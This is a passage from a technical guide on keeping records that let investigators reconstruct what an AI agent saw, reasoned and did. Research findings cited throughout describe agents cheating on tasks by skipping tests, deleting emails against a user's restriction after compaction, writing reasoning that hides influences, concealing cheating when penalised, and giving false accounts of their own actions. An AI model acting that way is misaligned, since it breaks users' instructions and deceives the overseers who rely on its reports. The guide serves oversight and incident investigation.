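| 1.41 | Tool name required in the name of a tool span; workflow spans; counts of reasoning tokens |
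| 1.42 | Generative AI conventions move to a separate repository |

The change in version 1.37, from mid-2025, matters most for old records. Before it, instrumentation emitted a separate event for each message, so anyone reading a conversation had to collect the events and put them in order. According to Greptime, long conversations produced so many events that the events were hard to query. Version 1.37 replaced them with three attributes, one each for the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages, which instrumentation can put on the span or in a single event. If capture was on, an investigator can now see the whole input to a model call, in order, in the record of that call.

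Two up-to-date programs can record the same model call differently because not all older instrumentation has switched to the newest form. To avoid breaking users' dashboards, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old form by default. Users get the newest form by setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. In May 2026, Groves found that OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation still defaulted to a form derived from version 1.28.

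Secondary sources disagree on whether the conventions are now stable. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry stabilised them in June 2026. OpenTelemetry's own pages do not support this. In April they gave the conventions the status "Development", the level below "Release Candidate" and "Stable". Around June, the conventions moved to a new repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there from the old page. Wang found that the conventions in the new repository were still in Development and had no official release by 21 August, and Holloran reports that everything there still had that status on 4 December. Shah also lists `gen_ai.system` as part of the standard, although version 1.37 had replaced that name a year earlier.

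As of December 2026, the conventions are usable but unstable, and names are still changing. The count of tokens written to a provider's cache is `cache_creation` in the April text but `cache_write` in Holloran's December example. Operators who expect to investigate old runs should record which version of the conventions each program used, because a query written for today's names may find nothing in last year's traces.

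### Competing attribute names

Several companies needed names for model calls before OpenTelemetry had any, and invented their own in 2023 and early 2024. Their names remain in use. In December 2025 a developer, zxzinn (2025), in *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, compared those of Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, with the standard ones:

| Content | Vercel's name | OpenTelemetry's name |
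|---|---|---|
| Input messages | `ai.prompt.messages` | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Model's response | `ai.response.text` | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Available tools | `ai.prompt.tools` | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |

Converting between them takes more than renaming. Vercel's response is a plain string, for example, while OpenTelemetry expects a list of structured messages.

Groves compared more than a dozen such tools in May 2026. OpenLLMetry, which Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions* presents as an extension of the standard, had renamed its `llm` attributes to `gen_ai` early that year, but some of its messages still lacked the standard structure. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including numbers. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving each call its own span, which could leave an investigator without the timing of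 individual calls. Adapters for OpenInference and Langfuse replaced correct `gen_ai` attributes with their own. Groves calls the ranking personal, and Datadog competes with some of the companies behind these tools, but the faults are specific enough for an operator to check. Some may have changed since. For instance, Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes an OpenInference conversion that writes both OpenInference's names and the `gen_ai` names.

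These mismatches are dangerous because they cause no error. According to Groves, a dashboard that queries the wrong name shows zero. An investigator who searches for `gen_ai.input.messages` and finds nothing could wrongly conclude that the operator had not captured the prompts, when they were in the trace under `ai.prompt.messages`.

One remedy is to translate the names in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a service that receives telemetry from many programs, processes it and passes it on. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes a configuration that converts OpenInference and OpenLLMetry names to `gen_ai` and can also redact text and sample traces. Converting the names simplifies queries, but the stored trace is an edited copy of what the program sent. The Collector's configuration should be kept with the trace as evidence because it may explain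 why a value is missing.

Operators can also check their programs' telemetry before anything goes wrong, using Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares it with the official list of attributes. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write instrumentation for new frameworks, check the output with Weaver and submit it to engineers for review. The check is particularly useful there because language models, Groves warns, tend to copy the older conventions, which are still the most common in existing code. Weaver can catch an outdated name or a number sent as text, but spans that pass the check can still omit a tool call that nobody instrumented.

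## Recording the context window and retrieved documents

Captured input messages show what the model read only if they match the text that reached the model. Most of that text never appears in the chat, and the harness or the provider may shorten, summarise or add to the input before the model reads it.

### How the input for one step is assembled

The system prompt and the tool descriptions go to the model with every call, not only the first, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains. For the refund agent's payment at step 12, the parts might be these:

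| Part of the input | In the refund run | In the visible chat? |
|---|---|---|
| Text added by the provider | Unknown to the shop | No |
| System prompt | The refund rules, today's date, the €100 limit | No |
| Tool definitions | What `issue_refund` and the other tools do, and their arguments | No |
| Memory entries | Anything saved from earlier sessions | No |
| Conversation | Ana Silva's complaint | Yes |
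| Earlier calls and results | The staff note, the two accounts, the order | No |

The system prompt usually comes from a template that software fills in with current values, so recording only the template's version would leave out the date and the limit. The input grows after every call, so the refund run had thirteen different inputs if the model made one tool call at a time.

When several agents share a run, each may get different context. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the planner gets the task and a checklist, while the coder gets the current analysis step and the relevant inputs. The software replaces large tool outputs with a short preview and an identifier. A transcript of the whole run would therefore not match what either agent read.

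Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the inputs help an investigation in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the step at which each failure became inevitable. An AI agent given the full records found that step in only 30% of cases. Its success rate fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without either the inputs or the description of the system.

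### Truncation before the model reads a result

A tool may return more text than the harness passes on to the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that looks for the causes of computer faults in Linux kernel records. The harness cut long tool results after a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest input filled less than 6% of the context window. Free space in the window therefore doesn't show that the model received everything.

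The cuts removed some kinds of information far more often than others. The results were JSON, a text format for structured data, with their fields always in the same order. Among the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. When the researchers applied the same cut to a result from a real deployment, it removed all 128 entries in the list that contained the culprit.

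An operator can see what the harness removed from a tool's result only if the log stores both the full result and the shortened text sent to the model. Sehgal and colleagues stored both, which let them replay 864 results and see exactly what each cut had deleted.

Missing text doesn't necessarily explain a failure. In a controlled experiment, the agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the text cut and 14 of 15 without the cut. With the cut, it found the answer in other ways, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. In a test on the larger deployment data, it was right in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without. The researchers consider the effect on accuracy an open question.

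Frameworks shorten text in different ways. Of the seven that Sehgal and colleagues examined, langchain-core kept only the first 500 characters of serialised tool output, and smolagents removed the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Another framework shortened only its own tracing data, so its trace could contain less than the model had read. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) also cut the middle of long outputs in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, because test results and failure summaries tend to come at the end. This is sensible for tests, but it would remove a warning halfway through a long staff note.

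### Clearing and compaction

Text that reached the model at one step may be gone at the next because the agent software has compacted the conversation. Agent software usually does this when the conversation fills 90–95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The agent in *Building an internal agent* compacts at 80%.

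A gentler method is to clear old tool results. Salle and colleagues tested a version of this in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The harness keeps about 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of recent results and replaces older ones with "[Old tool result content cleared]", but leaves the tool names and arguments in place. If the harness had cleared the staff note between steps 3 and 12, the model would have paid the refund without the note in its input. An investigator reading the full conversation would wrongly assume that the note was still in the input.

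Anthropic's interface can also compact the conversation and clear tool results and reasoning on Anthropic's servers. The operator's copy of the conversation may then contain text that the server removed before the model read the rest. To interpret that copy, an investigator needs the clearing settings and any list of edits returned with the response.

Summaries lose instructions as well as old results, and they lose some kinds of instruction more than others. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not accessing the internet, which were stated once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, because each summary drew on the one before. This happened even though the prompt for the summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed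 greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

The same study examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An AI model judged whether each constraint had survived and put the overall loss at 19%, while a different judge put it at 24.5%. This pattern is a problem for investigations, which often depend on whether an agent's context showed that something was off limits.

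Recording the time of each compaction also helps investigators work out what caused a failure. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the rules lost in compaction could not explain why it started. Without those times, a reader could easily conclude that the lost rules were the cause.

The harness can shorten the model's input without destroying the original. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Salle et al., 2026), the harness shortens old tool results in the model's working view and keeps the full run in separate files. An investigator needs the full history to see what was removed from the model's view, and the working view at each step to see when it was removed. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the history to a file and telling the agent where to find it, which lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark from 0.38 to about 0.24. If an archive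 is only for investigators, the harness doesn't need to tell the agent about it.

### Conversations held by the provider

Some interfaces let the provider store the conversation. In OpenAI's Responses interface, an application can send a new message with the identifier of the previous response, and the server supplies the earlier text. A copy of the request might then contain little more than "yes, go ahead" and an identifier. According to Bolin's account, Codex instead sends the whole conversation each time, partly to support customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. An operator who relies on the provider's storage should save the full conversation separately, because the provider may delete its copy before anyone investigates.

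Compaction by the provider can be harder to examine. Bolin describes an OpenAI function that shortens a Codex conversation by returning a list of items to use in its place. One item is encrypted, so the operator can store it and send it back but cannot read it. The operator's records therefore may not show whether the shortened conversation kept a user's restriction.

### Why a document identifier is not enough

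Retrieval adds another copy of the text that can change. A typical system splits documents into passages and builds an index, a searchable copy of the collection. It then ranks the passages by how well they match a query and puts the top few in the model's input. The staff note's identifier leads only to its current wording. Even the edit history may not show what the agent read, because the index could have kept serving an old wording until the next rebuild. A rebuild can also split the documents at different points, so that "passage 7" is now a different paragraph, or change the ranking, so that the same query no longer finds the note.

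These are the things to store for each retrieval:

| Record | Use in the refund investigation |
|---|---|
| The inserted text, or its hash plus a copy kept elsewhere | Shows the wording that the model read |
| Document identifier and version | Leads to the note's author and later corrections |
| Index version and search settings | Allow the same search to be run again |
| Query | Shows what the agent was looking for |
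| Ranking, including results left out | Shows whether a newer note was available |
| Position in the input | Shows whether the note stood near the request or deep in a long history |

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text, can confirm that a surviving copy is identical to what the model read, but it cannot restore a lost one. For a page that anyone can edit, the operator needs to save the text itself, though storage systems can avoid storing duplicates. The text's position in the input also matters because, as Salle and colleagues note from earlier research, models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long input.

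A single hash of the whole collection takes less storage but is less informative. *From Retrieval to Customer Context* (2026), which compares systems for analysing customer feedback, records a hash of the collection and another of the configuration for its runs, along with the model and tool versions. If one of the 9,432 feedback records changed, the hash would show that the collection had changed but not which record was different.

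A saved search result may be incomplete. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a system that archives old tool results word for word and warns that these files contain only what the tool returned to the model. If the tool returned only the first page of a longer note, the rest would exist only in the source.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much diagnosis depends on this kind of information. Zhu and Pu generated 216 artificial runs in which a component chose a wrong but valid reference early on and a later step used it to update the wrong record, much as in the refund run. Five AI models then tried to diagnose the failures. When the models saw only names, statuses and similar fields, they detected nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. With full records, they found between 34% and 97% of the origins, depending on the model.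 Hiding the retrieved documents and the table of references greatly reduced some models' accuracy. All the faults came from one artificial family. The view that Zhu and Pu call OpenTelemetry-compatible has only generic fields, so these results don't apply to traces with full content capture.

### Where to capture the input

An operator can capture the input in the application code, in the harness or on the network, while the provider can capture it on its servers. Each place gives a different view:

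| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Templates, queries, rankings and documents that were considered but not used | Later changes by the harness, and calls from code that nobody instrumented |
| Harness | Full tool results, truncation, compaction and the assembled request | Changes on the provider's servers, and errors in its own logging |
| Network proxy | The request as sent and the response as received | Text removed earlier, the reasons for including a document, and history held by the provider |
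| Provider | The final input, including its own additions and edits | Text the operator discarded, and what happened after a tool call |

Existing tools differ in where they record the context. SeeCtx works inside the application and lists the sources that were available and those that entered the input. It also marks whether a stored record contains the original text, a shortened version or only hashes. ContextSpy intercepts requests between a coding agent and the model's interface and tracks how they change over a session. Chen and colleagues likewise collected their traces with software placed in front of the model interface, so they didn't have to modify the agents.

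A proxy is a useful check on the harness because it doesn't depend on what the harness logs. But a proxy can also alter the traffic. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes one that both measures and manages Claude Code's context. With such a proxy, the operator has to record the request after the proxy has changed it.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies and found that most logging methods are built into the agent's software and that only a few also observe the agent from outside. Outside observers usually lack the context to tell which agent or task a request belongs to. For agents that can cause serious harm, an operator's best option is to capture the assembled request both in the harness and at a proxy, then compare hashes of the two copies. If the hashes differ, either something changed the request after the harness logged it or the harness logged it wrongly. Neither copy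 shows what the provider did with the request after receiving it.

Built-in displays of the context window are weaker evidence than a stored copy of each input and do not replace it. Letta's *Context Window Viewer* shows the information currently available to an agent's model, which helps a developer watching a live run. Snowflake's *Context management* warns that its breakdown of the window is an estimate. A reply in *Context window contents visualizer*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, says that the first version of Cursor's display focused on broad categories such as rules, tools and conversation.

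### A minimal record for one model call

For an agent with harmful powers, the record of each model call should contain at least the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Run, step, trace and span identifiers, time, harness version |
| Model | Name requested, exact version that answered, provider, response identifier |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, random seed, reasoning effort, output limit |
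| Input | Every part in order, with its source and version, including tool definitions and memory entries |
| Retrieval | The query, index version, ranking and inserted passages |
| Changes | Each truncation, clearing or compaction since the last call, with the text before and after and the rule or prompt used |
| Provider state | Identifiers of stored conversations, server-side settings and any reported edits |
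| Output | The complete response, including tool calls, the reason it ended and token counts |

Salle and colleagues list four model names, but only one, `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, includes a date, and an undated name may not identify the exact version. They also list the reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers and ranged from "medium" to "max".

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Even at 0, a model may respond differently to the same input, so Sehgal and colleagues ran each test three times at that setting. The record allows a fair replay but does not guarantee the same output.

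The provider's token count offers a rough check on whether the stored text matches the model's input. If the count is much higher than the stored text should produce, the server may have added something. If it is much lower, some of the stored text may never have reached the model.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can test this record. The researchers asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the conversation. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion. In the session shown in the paper, the agent deleted ten emails.

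The input field for the deletion call doesn't contain the restriction. It contains a summary that describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Someone reading only the chat would see the restriction, the agent's suggestions, the word "continue" and the deletions, and would probably conclude that the agent had ignored the user or taken "continue" as permission. The changes field contains the original conversation, with the restriction, next to the summary that replaced it. A model wrote that summary, so the call that produced it needs its own record.

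The record shows where the restriction was lost, but it does not prove that the loss caused the deletions. In 100 sessions, no agent deleted anything before compaction, and 30 did afterwards. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had dropped the restriction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the restriction after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. An investigator would therefore have to replay the call many times with and without the restriction. If the provider had performed the compaction and returned an encrypted result, the changes field would show when compaction happened but not whether the restriction survived.

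Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy: extracting the user's constraints before compaction and appending them to the summary. This kept more than 90% of constraints in their three controlled settings, while the ordinary methods they tested kept 17% on average. The extracted constraints would also give investigators a short, readable list of the restrictions in force at each step.

### Turning contexts into analysable records

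A stored input of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, and the next step's input may differ by only a few lines. *Context Viewer* (Sriraman, Isaac and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that makes such inputs easier to examine. A language model divides the text into meaningful units, identifies topics and assigns each unit to one. The user can correct the topics by revising the prompts, then filter the units or compare two runs side by side. The tool's intended uses include analysing failures and checking what compaction has kept.

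nilenso's *Fight context rot with context observability* (2025), from the company where the tool originated, gives measurements from an early version. It split messages longer than 500 tokens and took about 15 seconds to analyse a conversation of 13,000 tokens, or 40 seconds for 35,000. In one run of a program that writes software requirements, a typing error had caused the same specification to appear under two names, and the duplicate filled about 13% of the context. Repeated versions of the program's output had grown to 41%. The developer had suspected the repetition but not the duplicate.

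These figures come from one developer's project and do not measure whether the categories were right. A model's label is an interpretation, so an investigator should be able to trace it back to the original words. The compiler in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) helps by keeping line numbers consistent across its views of a log.

*ContextRender* (2026) relies on more direct evidence. It detects when an agent uses a value from an earlier tool result and links that use to the result where the value first appeared. In the refund run, it would link account C-2087 in the payment to the output of `find_customer`, but not to the staff note that led the model to choose the older account, because the note didn't contain the account number.

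## The model's written reasoning as a record

A complete record of the input shows that the staff note was in the context window when the refund agent chose account C-2087, but not whether the note influenced the choice. The model's reasoning text might show that it did, for example if it contained the sentence "The note puts refunds on the older account, so I'll use C-2087". But most operators of closed models never receive the raw reasoning text, and experiments show that reasoning text often omits what influenced an answer.

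### Who holds the reasoning text

Reasoning text can reach an operator as the raw words the model generated, as a summary, as an encrypted block that only the provider can read, or not at all. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. According to Anthropic's current *Thinking* documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Newer Claude models return an empty text field unless the operator asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Either way, the response includes a `signature`, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the harness sends back so that the model can continue from it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a 600-character signature and no reasoning text in Claude Code's session logs.

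OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes a similar arrangement. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compares providers and shows that several companies that publish their models' weights do return the raw text.

| Provider | Readable reasoning | Default | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
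| Anthropic | Summary | Empty on newer models | In every reasoning block |
| OpenAI | Summary | Left out | Returned by default when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Google | Summary | Left out | In every reasoning step |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Raw text | Returned | Not needed |

Operators who request reasoning summaries don't always get them. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff confirms that two models sometimes left out the summary, particularly when the request included tools, as an agent's requests do. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, the user JD42 reported that one summary setting had stopped producing any text. An empty summary therefore doesn't show that the model acted without reasoning. OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens each response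 used, and an operator who stores that number can at least see how much text is missing.

After an incident, usually only the provider could produce the raw reasoning text. Anthropic's servers decrypt the signature whenever the harness sends it back, so Anthropic could presumably recover the reasoning from blocks the operator had kept, even after deleting its own logs. The developer guides from Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe a way for investigators to request the raw text. Investigators did use raw reasoning in 2026 after the Hugging Face intrusion, but those agents were OpenAI's own.

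If the operator has not kept the encrypted blocks, the reasoning can be recovered only from the provider's logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Approved customers could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a similar initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can save the raw text themselves, and may be the only ones who have it.

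Encrypted reasoning blocks also restrict what an investigator can replay. With the newest Claude models, a request can fail if anything before a reasoning block has changed. OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onwards drop the affected reasoning instead. So an investigator can't delete the staff note from the history and rerun only the payment step with the model's later reasoning intact. Blocks from some Claude models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so an outside investigator would need the operator's cooperation.

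### What reasoning text can add

Like the two database runs that Vispute and Kadam describe, the refund could have followed from very different reasoning. The agent might have written any of these before step 12:

- **A plan:** "Refund the older account, then tell her the money is on its way."
- **A misread instruction:** "The note says refunds always go to the older account under a name." The note applied only to people who had two accounts.
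- **Awareness of a limit:** "The addresses differ, so this may be someone else, but nobody checks refunds under €100."

The misreading calls for a clearer note or a check on addresses. The remark about unchecked refunds is much more serious, because a model that pays a refund despite writing that it is probably a mistake may do the same in other tasks.

Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of one of OpenAI's agents in which the agent's reasoning contained a strategy to cheat by skipping unit tests. Without a record of that reasoning, an investigator could have thought the agent skipped the tests by mistake.

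### Tests of whether reasoning reflects the cause

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't observe this directly, so they often test it by introducing a known influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and select the cases in which the model switches to that option. They then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

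*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test with six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long and detailed explanation is not necessarily complete. Models trained with rewards for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

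Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases that could be judged from text, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
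| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag contains the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models more often disclosed hints that involved breaking rules than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds for agents, a model's reasoning text is more likely to mention a stolen password it used than an ordinary staff note it relied on.

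The exact acknowledgment rates vary with the test and the scoring method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Judging the same responses by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. An investigator can't use any of these numbers as the probability that a particular piece of reasoning is complete. Outsiders also can't run the test properly on the newest closed models, because the summary may have left out an acknowledgment that was in the full reasoning.

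*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without hints or other biasing instructions. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not always faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their reasoning and justified whichever option they had chosen.

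Reasoning can also disclose a decision and still mislead the reader about it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models tasks that required them to follow a source and classified the reasoning they wrote when prompted. In 65.1% of cases, and 96.7% of those on safety and social topics, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. Claude's reasoning looks responsible on its own, so a reader needs the original instruction to see that the model replaced the task with a different one.

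One explanation for these failures is that the model doesn't always need the written reasoning to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. In other cases the reasoning was "performative", continuing long after the model had settled on its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations that found cases where the model made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests more directly whether the model uses its reasoning, by inserting errors into it and checking whether the rest of the response follows them.

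This suggests that an agent's written reasoning is a more reliable record of a long plan than of a quick choice between two accounts. That is an extrapolation, since most of these experiments used short questions rather than runs with hundreds of tool calls.

### Reasoning before an act and explanations after it

If the shop's staff asked the agent why it had paid C-2087, its answer would be weaker evidence than reasoning written before the payment. The earlier reasoning was part of the input from which the model generated the tool call, so unlike a later explanation, it could have influenced the call. The question may also imply that the payment was wrong and prompt the agent to apologize or make excuses.

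The model may no longer have its earlier reasoning when it is asked to explain an action. Older Claude models lose it when the user sends a new message, and OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also lose it by default. Compaction may have removed the staff note as well. The model then has to work out a plausible reason from what remains in its context window, much as an outsider would.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) compares such explanations with the results of experiments that edit a prompt, rerun the model and measure whether its behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 of 30, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

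The researchers also gave models prompts with planted hints and later asked them to explain their answers. Qwen3.5-397B was right about whether the hint had mattered 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the transcript of that conversation, was right 64% of the time. In a separate test, two smaller models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself, so there was no sign that a model had private knowledge of what caused its behaviour. Earlier studies of this question disagree, and the test covered only models with about 8 billion parameters. Still, there is little reason to think that an agent's explanation of its actions adds much to what a careful reader could infer from the log.

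An agent's explanation can still suggest a hypothesis to test. If the refund agent names the staff note as the cause, the shop can rerun the step without the note. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1–2 per investigation on the model that designed and judged the experiments, but repeating a long agent run would cost more. Accepting an explanation without testing it is risky. For example, a coding agent gave a false account of its own accident in 2025.

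Messages written during a run need similar caution. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Some newer Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching before tool calls. When an operator requests summaries, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning, so someone reading "Confirmed the customer's account" in the log cannot tell which one it is.

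### What an investigator can infer

Researchers disagree about how much weight reasoning text deserves. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, argues that people have concluded too much from the failures, because reasoning text can be useful for monitoring without containing every influence. METR compares it to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that require memory or planning. On this view, reasoning text is the best available evidence of intent, because a complicated plan is hard to carry out without writing parts of it down.

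The alternatives to written reasoning are also weak. Tool calls rarely show why the agent made them. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help an AI investigator predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

METR's argument supports conclusions from what the written reasoning contains. If the reasoning sets out a specific plan and the tool calls then carry it out, the investigator can conclude that the plan came first and probably guided the calls. If the reasoning mentions that the two addresses differ, the model had registered the difference before it paid. This rules out that the model overlooked the difference, though it doesn't establish anything like human intent.

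*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* disagrees, arguing that researchers have relied too much on reasoning text to reveal what models "think". The experiments support this objection when an investigator draws conclusions from what the reasoning omits or from the justification it gives. The staff note may have caused the refund agent's payment even if the reasoning never mentions it, and a respectable reason that the agent gives may have had no effect. Rerunning the agent without the note provides much better evidence on both points. An omission from a summary is even weaker evidence than one from the full reasoning, because the model that wrote the summary may have left out the important sentence.

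Training can make the absence of suspicious reasoning even less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious should therefore ask whether the provider rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning during training. The operator's own records will not contain this information.

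## Tool calls and their effects on outside systems

A tool call passes through several programs between the model and the outside system. Any of them can block it, change it or send it twice, and the agent's log may show none of this. To find out what a call did, an investigator needs records from each of these programs, the machine that ran the call and the system it changed.

### The life of a call

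When the refund agent's model asks for `issue_refund`, the harness parses the request, checks whether the agent may make it, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. Each stage should leave a record:

| Stage | Record to keep | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model's exact output for the call, with an identifier | Nobody can tell whether the model or the harness chose the account |
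| Parsing | The parsed arguments, or the parsing error | Malformed calls disappear |
| Permission check | The decision, the rule or person behind it, and any change to the arguments | A refused attempt looks as if it never happened |
| Execution | The command as run, start and end times, exit code, time limit and every retry | A timeout looks like a failure, and two attempts look like one |
| Result | The full output and error text, with their original size | Shortened text looks complete |
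| Next input | The result as the model received it | The model seems to have read text that the harness removed |

An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 usually means success. But in Bash, a common command shell, `pytest | tail` normally returns the exit code of `tail`, so the log can show 0 even when the tests failed.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the records that Claude Code can export. Each tool call has an identifier that links its permission decision to its result and, if tracing is on, to its span. Claude Code writes a result event only if the tool ran, so a refused call appears only in a separate decision event. An operator who exports only result events would not see that the agent had tried something forbidden.

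The decision event also records the source of the decision, such as a user's answer or an automatic rule. The value `config` covers several kinds of rule and doesn't identify which one applied. Claude Code also records `config` when the permission request fails. Before version 2.1.216, it labelled such failures `user_reject`, as if a person had said no, so an investigator needs the version number to read old logs correctly. According to Anthropic, Cowork, another of its agents, uses a separate value, "unavailable", when an automatic check can't run or finish, and then denies the call.

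A permission decision in Claude Code can rewrite the tool's input, so the approved arguments may differ from the ones the model wrote. Even with detailed logging on, the event log truncates any argument longer than 512 characters and limits all the arguments together to about 4,000 characters. The event includes the input's original size, so a reader can at least tell when text is missing.

### When the command that runs differs from the log

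Even a complete log of a tool call can differ from what ran, because a shell command passes through several programs, each with its own rules for quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks. For example, `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test`.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often tool calls fail to execute as intended. They divided the path of a command into five steps: the harness packages the arguments, a wrapper passes them to a shell, the shell parses the command, the operating system hands the arguments to the target program, and that program parses them again.

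Rerunning old commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers kept each harness's way of starting a shell but replaced the program that would carry out the command with a "witness" that only reports what it received. Because two different texts can mean the same thing to a shell, they compared the texts using the receiving program's own parser. The first hop where the meaning differed was the one that had changed the call.

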